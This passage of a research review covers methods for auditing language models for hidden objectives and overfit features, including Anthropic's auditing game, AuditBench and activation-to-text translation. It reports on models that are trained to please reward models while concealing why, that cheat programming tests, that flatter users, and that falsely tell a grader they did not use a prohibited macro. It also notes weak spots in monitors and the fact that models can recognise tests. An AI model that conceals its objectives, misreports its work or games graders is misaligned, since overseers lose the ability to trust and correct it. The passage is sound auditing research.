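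For a model with 100 million weights, *H* would have 10¹⁶ entries, so researchers must approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum, which it rarely does. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested how well three approximations work for language models. They trained one model on all the data and a second on the same data without any sentences that had a certain property, such as containing "himself" or "herself". They then looked for test cases where only the first model gave the correct form a higher probability, for example "The boy hurt himself" over "The boy hurt herself". Since the first model must have learned the difference from the removed sentences, a good method should rank those sentences highly.

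On average, the highly ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always have the property. How many did, and how the others were relevant, depended on the property, the size of the model and the approximation. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier tests on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, where documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another test, an ordinary keyword search did better at finding supporting text.

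An influential example that lacks the expected property could be a mistake, but it could also show an auditor something new. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to look for sentences that teach a grammatical rule indirectly. Sindlinger and colleagues report that removing the most influential sentences their filters had missed lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. So the method had found useful evidence that nobody had known how to describe.

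*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) applies the same idea to parts of a model, including neurons and SAE features, and checks the results by removing or adding the identified examples during training. This could help an auditor when a feature's description is vague. If the examples that shaped a "female pronouns" feature were all about nurses, the auditor would have a reason to test the feature on doctors.

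Influence functions are better suited to memorised examples than to shortcuts. Removing a memorised example changes the answer, but if the filter learned the Monday rule from 10,000 invoices, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each has a tiny score. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the underlying definition of influence tends to miss such group effects. The ranking may still put Monday invoices at the top, but somebody has to notice what they have in common. In Adebayo and colleagues' blinded test, similar rankings did not lead people to reject the flawed model. A combination of features is even harder to notice, because the top-ranked emails would share many properties besides being invoices sent on a Monday.

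### Combinations that the data do not contain

All of these methods work from existing examples, but some faulty combinations may have none. If the training photographs in Hubinger's example never show a dog and a cat together, analysts cannot predict from counts of the data that a network will label the pair a rifle. No training example directly taught the network this error, which comes from how it generalizes to the new combination.

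An auditor could look for such gaps by finding pairs of tags that hardly ever occur together. These are in the same table that Jiang and colleagues searched for pairs with a high NPMI. If two tags each appear in 5% of 10,000 documents, they should share about 25 documents by chance. If they share none, the auditor can write a few inputs with both properties and see how the model responds. For tags that each appear in 1% of documents, the expected number is only one, so finding none could easily be chance. Most pairs of rare features would therefore look like gaps, and the auditor would again have far too many to test.

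## How have audits of whole language models gone?

Auditors of a whole language model cannot test every rare combination of properties, so they usually look for odd behaviour and then try to find its cause. Researchers have practised this mostly on models with a planted objective or habit. Anthropic has also described unplanted faults that its staff investigated before releasing two models in 2026.

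### A model trained to please its graders

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a larger version of the auditing game that Olah's team played with image classifiers. One group of researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to find it without knowing how the group had trained the model.

The objective concerned reward models. Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI system that imitates human judgements and scores the chatbot's answers. The chatbot learns to give answers that score highly, including any that the reward model overrates by mistake. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, or biases. In one, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette.

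The researchers started with Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained it on artificial documents that presented all 52 biases as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and never to admit why it behaved this way. The resulting model exploited biases it had only read about in the documents, such as the five left out of the second step. Nothing connected the 52 behaviours except the claim that reward models liked them, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models rather than 47 separate habits.

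### What the four teams found

The four teams had different levels of access to the model. Three also received a representative sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, the researchers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its cause and a list of other behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and identify the 52 biases.

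The three teams with training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. On the fastest team, one researcher used SAE features to find the crucial documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that activated. One was also active on training documents about the biases of reward models.

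The teams also used behavioural tests. They chatted with the model and noted many quirks, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe. When they asked it to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the opening words of its answer in the style of private notes, and the model sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models. These clues helped, but the breakthrough came when the teams found the small part of the training data that described the biases. They could then read the full list of biases or ask the model what it knew about the subject.

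### Was it the SAE or the search?

After the game, Anthropic's researchers studied eight auditing techniques more closely, this time knowing the answer. Their analysis made the 90-minute success less impressive. The researcher's prompt was about an AI with concerning behaviours, and the crucial documents were also about unintended behaviour in AI systems. With the same prompt, an ordinary search tool that ranks documents by similarity of meaning found them just as well.

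SAEs had a clearer advantage when the auditor started from a quirk, such as the model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for similar text returned only other recipes. But SAE features for reward model biases were active alongside cooking features as the model wrote the recipe. The researchers switched the bias features on and off and confirmed that these features caused the model to add chocolate.

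Another technique was to have the model write both sides of a conversation. The researchers had trained it to keep its objective out of its own answers, but not out of messages it wrote as the user. Some of these user messages were direct questions about the objective. Anthropic concluded that the work did not settle whether interpretability is useful for audits in practice, and advised against drawing strong conclusions from a comparison of only four teams.

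### One objective or many small faults

Each of the 52 behaviours closely resembles an overfit feature. Adding chocolate, for example, helps in training because of a pattern that has nothing to do with good cooking. But in this model the behaviours had a common cause, and one set of documents described them all, so a team that understood one behaviour could recover the rest. If a model had learned 52 unrelated shortcuts, an auditor who worked out why it added chocolate would learn nothing about the other 51, and there would probably be no document describing them.

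The game therefore probably makes audits look more effective than they would be against many small overfit features. The teams also knew that the model had a fault and received an example of it. The game was harder in one respect, because the researchers had trained the model to conceal its objective, and ordinary overfit features involve no concealment. This probably matters less, because a model that conceals nothing may still be unable to describe its shortcuts. The model in the game could describe its biases because it had learned about them from written documents.

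### Testing the auditor's tools

A person can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, which made it possible to repeat the investigation with different tools.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in most answers, while others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain situations. They planted each behaviour in two ways. One used 3,000 conversations in which the model demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other used 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour.

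They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The weaker method used only examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, while the stronger one also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had one additional tool in most tests. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. This rule is generous because a real auditor would also have to check the wrong guesses. Each tool had 896 runs, 16 per model. The table gives the paper's overall success rates for individual tools.

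| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries and transcripts of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

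In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the chat format. The techniques helped the agent only when the helper, another language model, generated many varied inputs for it, ran them all and returned the results.

The researchers also tested five tools that use the model's internals. On models trained with documents and the weaker concealment method, the tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On models trained with demonstrations and the same concealment method, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. With the stronger concealment method, the tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. SAEs in particular gave little benefit on any type of model.

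Models learn overfit features from examples rather than descriptions, so the results for models trained with demonstrations are probably more relevant. Text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained with documents, probably because continuing a text leads the model to reproduce what those documents contained. On models trained with demonstrations and the stronger concealment method, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

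### A behaviour with two conditions

One of the planted behaviours depends on a combination of who the user is and what they ask for. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Neither asking for feedback nor working at Anthropic is suspicious by itself, and an auditor who asks for feedback without claiming to work there will see nothing wrong.

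The agent rarely found this behaviour with chat alone, and none of the tools that use the model's internals helped. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one, both with the weaker concealment method, when it could have the model write users' messages with the helper. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent learned which condition to test.

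This result is encouraging for finding combinations, but it depended on the fine-tuning data containing many such users. If the two conditions had occurred together in only one in 10,000 training conversations, and the model had written users' messages in the same proportions, 100 messages would have had a 1% chance of including the combination.

### Useful evidence that did not help

A tool that provides good evidence on its own may still fail to help an investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

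In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never used it. When the agent could choose the start of the model's answer, it often picked words the model would probably have written anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. When it had summaries of automated test conversations, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. This helped it identify a model that agrees with users even when they are wrong, raising its successes from 17 of 64 runs to 41. But its successes fell from 60 to 37 with a model that withholds information to protect animals. Steering models towards honesty produced false confessions, which the agent then pursued.

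The agent also failed in some cases where it had good evidence. One model was trained to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that produced only the answers needed to pass the tests. The SAE tool found directly relevant features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more and more cheerful during a conversation. The summaries described this plainly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

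SAEs did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. On the version trained with documents and the weaker concealment method, the agent succeeded once in 16 runs with chat alone and eight times with SAE features. But it succeeded 15 times using text completion with a helper, without access to the model's internals.

The agent was a fairly small model, and the gap may shrink with more capable ones. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, while a behaviour that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse and harder to find. Many small overfit features would be diffuse in this way.

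### Turning activations into text

A newer approach to audits uses a pair of language models developed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The verbaliser explains activations in text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into activations. Both start as copies of the model under study. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstructed activations are close to the originals, and improves the reconstructor's use of the explanations.

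The quality of the reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A pair that always produced this average would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1. The copies first learn from summaries of the text the model is reading, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

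A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and a rare overfit feature could easily be part of that 30%. If a feature accounts for 0.1% of the variance, mentioning it can raise the score by only about 0.001, so training barely rewards the verbaliser for including it. The feature might still determine the model's answer, as small planted marks sometimes did in the fine-tuning contests.

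Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler way to read activations, the J++ lens, which uses one matrix per layer to read concepts from a model's middle layers. It is based on Jacobians, tables of how much each output of a computation changes when each input changes slightly. An earlier version averaged these tables over many positions in text, including some that produced mostly noise. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a table for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In preliminary tests, it revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably. Discarding groups might be a disadvantage for an auditor if unusual inputs tend to fall into them.

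### How researchers measure the errors

A good reconstruction does not guarantee a true explanation, because the verbaliser could, for instance, use a private code that only the reconstructor can decode. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

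To measure how often the explanations were false, another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was used to list and check the claims each one made about the input text. The verbaliser often made false claims, but most were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurred at several nearby tokens was more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

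All of these tests concern the input text, which anyone can read. The important claims in an audit are about what the model is computing, and researchers have no known answers to check them against. They therefore look for recurring themes and test them with other methods.

The translations did improve one audit. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the model trained to please reward models, without access to its training data. The agent found the model's objective in 12% to 15% of runs with the translations, compared with less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. An SAE trained on general text had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward model biases.

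The choice of layer mattered. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward model biases. Explanations of activations from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, so an auditor without this knowledge might have chosen a different layer and missed the objective.

When the agent could search only training data from the first stage, which contained the crucial documents, it often found them almost immediately, and the translations did not help. When it could search data from every stage, it did worse because it concentrated on the later stages. Translations helped the agent connect quirks to their common cause, but did not significantly increase the number of quirks it found. For a model with many unrelated overfit features, the number of quirks found would matter more than connecting them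 to a common cause.

### Inspections before release

Anthropic used these translations when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. In most of the published cases, the inspectors began with a strange response rather than working through a catalogue of features. They then translated activations from the conversation, looked for recurring themes and tested the resulting explanation in another way.

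One of the faults the inspectors found closely fits the definition of overfitting. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In one conversation, the translations referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the inspectors replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five conversations, each involving a different language, the translations repeatedly mentioned the language the model later used and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

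The inspectors suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. In those examples, faint signs of a foreign speaker in an English prompt predicted a foreign-language response, but the pattern was wrong for actual users. Learning it would still have improved the model's score on a held-out test taken from the same faulty data.

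*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that claims about a model's internals should make predictions and be open to disproof. The inspectors' explanation met this standard because it predicted that faulty examples existed, and a search could have found none. This is probably the best evidence that inspecting a model's internals can help diagnose an overfit pattern that nobody planted. However, a Russian answer to an English question is easy to notice, so the inspectors explained a known fault rather than discovering a hidden one.

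Automated behavioural tests also showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translations suggested that it had already worked out the answer itself. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, and the earlier answer influenced the final one more than the tool's result did.

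In the audit of Mythos Preview, the inspectors examined a training task that prohibited macros, which are shortcuts in computer code. The model used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. The translations described this line as a way to mislead the grader, although the model had written nothing about misleading the grader.

The inspectors also checked, across many conversations, whether the model represented a test as a test. If it did, its good behaviour in the test might not carry over to real use. They translated activations at 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any translation referred to an evaluation. They flagged responses on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users.

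Even rare translation errors can cause false alarms under this rule. If one translation in 1,000 wrongly mentioned an evaluation, and these errors were independent, about 5% of responses would be flagged by mistake. The rule can also miss real cases. In a simulated blackmail scenario, it flagged fewer responses than the number in which the model openly wrote that it might be in a test, partly because the 50 tokens covered only a small part of each long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the percentages to compare tests, not as absolute rates.

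The amount of text generated also limits these inspections. The verbaliser produces hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads. At 300 tokens per activation, translating every token of a 5,000-token response would produce 1.5 million tokens, which somebody would then have to read or summarise.

### A change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its original goal of explaining a model completely by breaking it into components and describing how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that this has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. The team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misbehaviour that does not appear in a model's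 writing. Anthropic already runs monitors based on interpretability tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The change is partly a response to more capable models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so auditors can learn less by reading what it writes. Anthropic also needs to investigate real incidents, including some in which its models attacked real people's computer systems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It gave up ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models in favour of more immediate problems.
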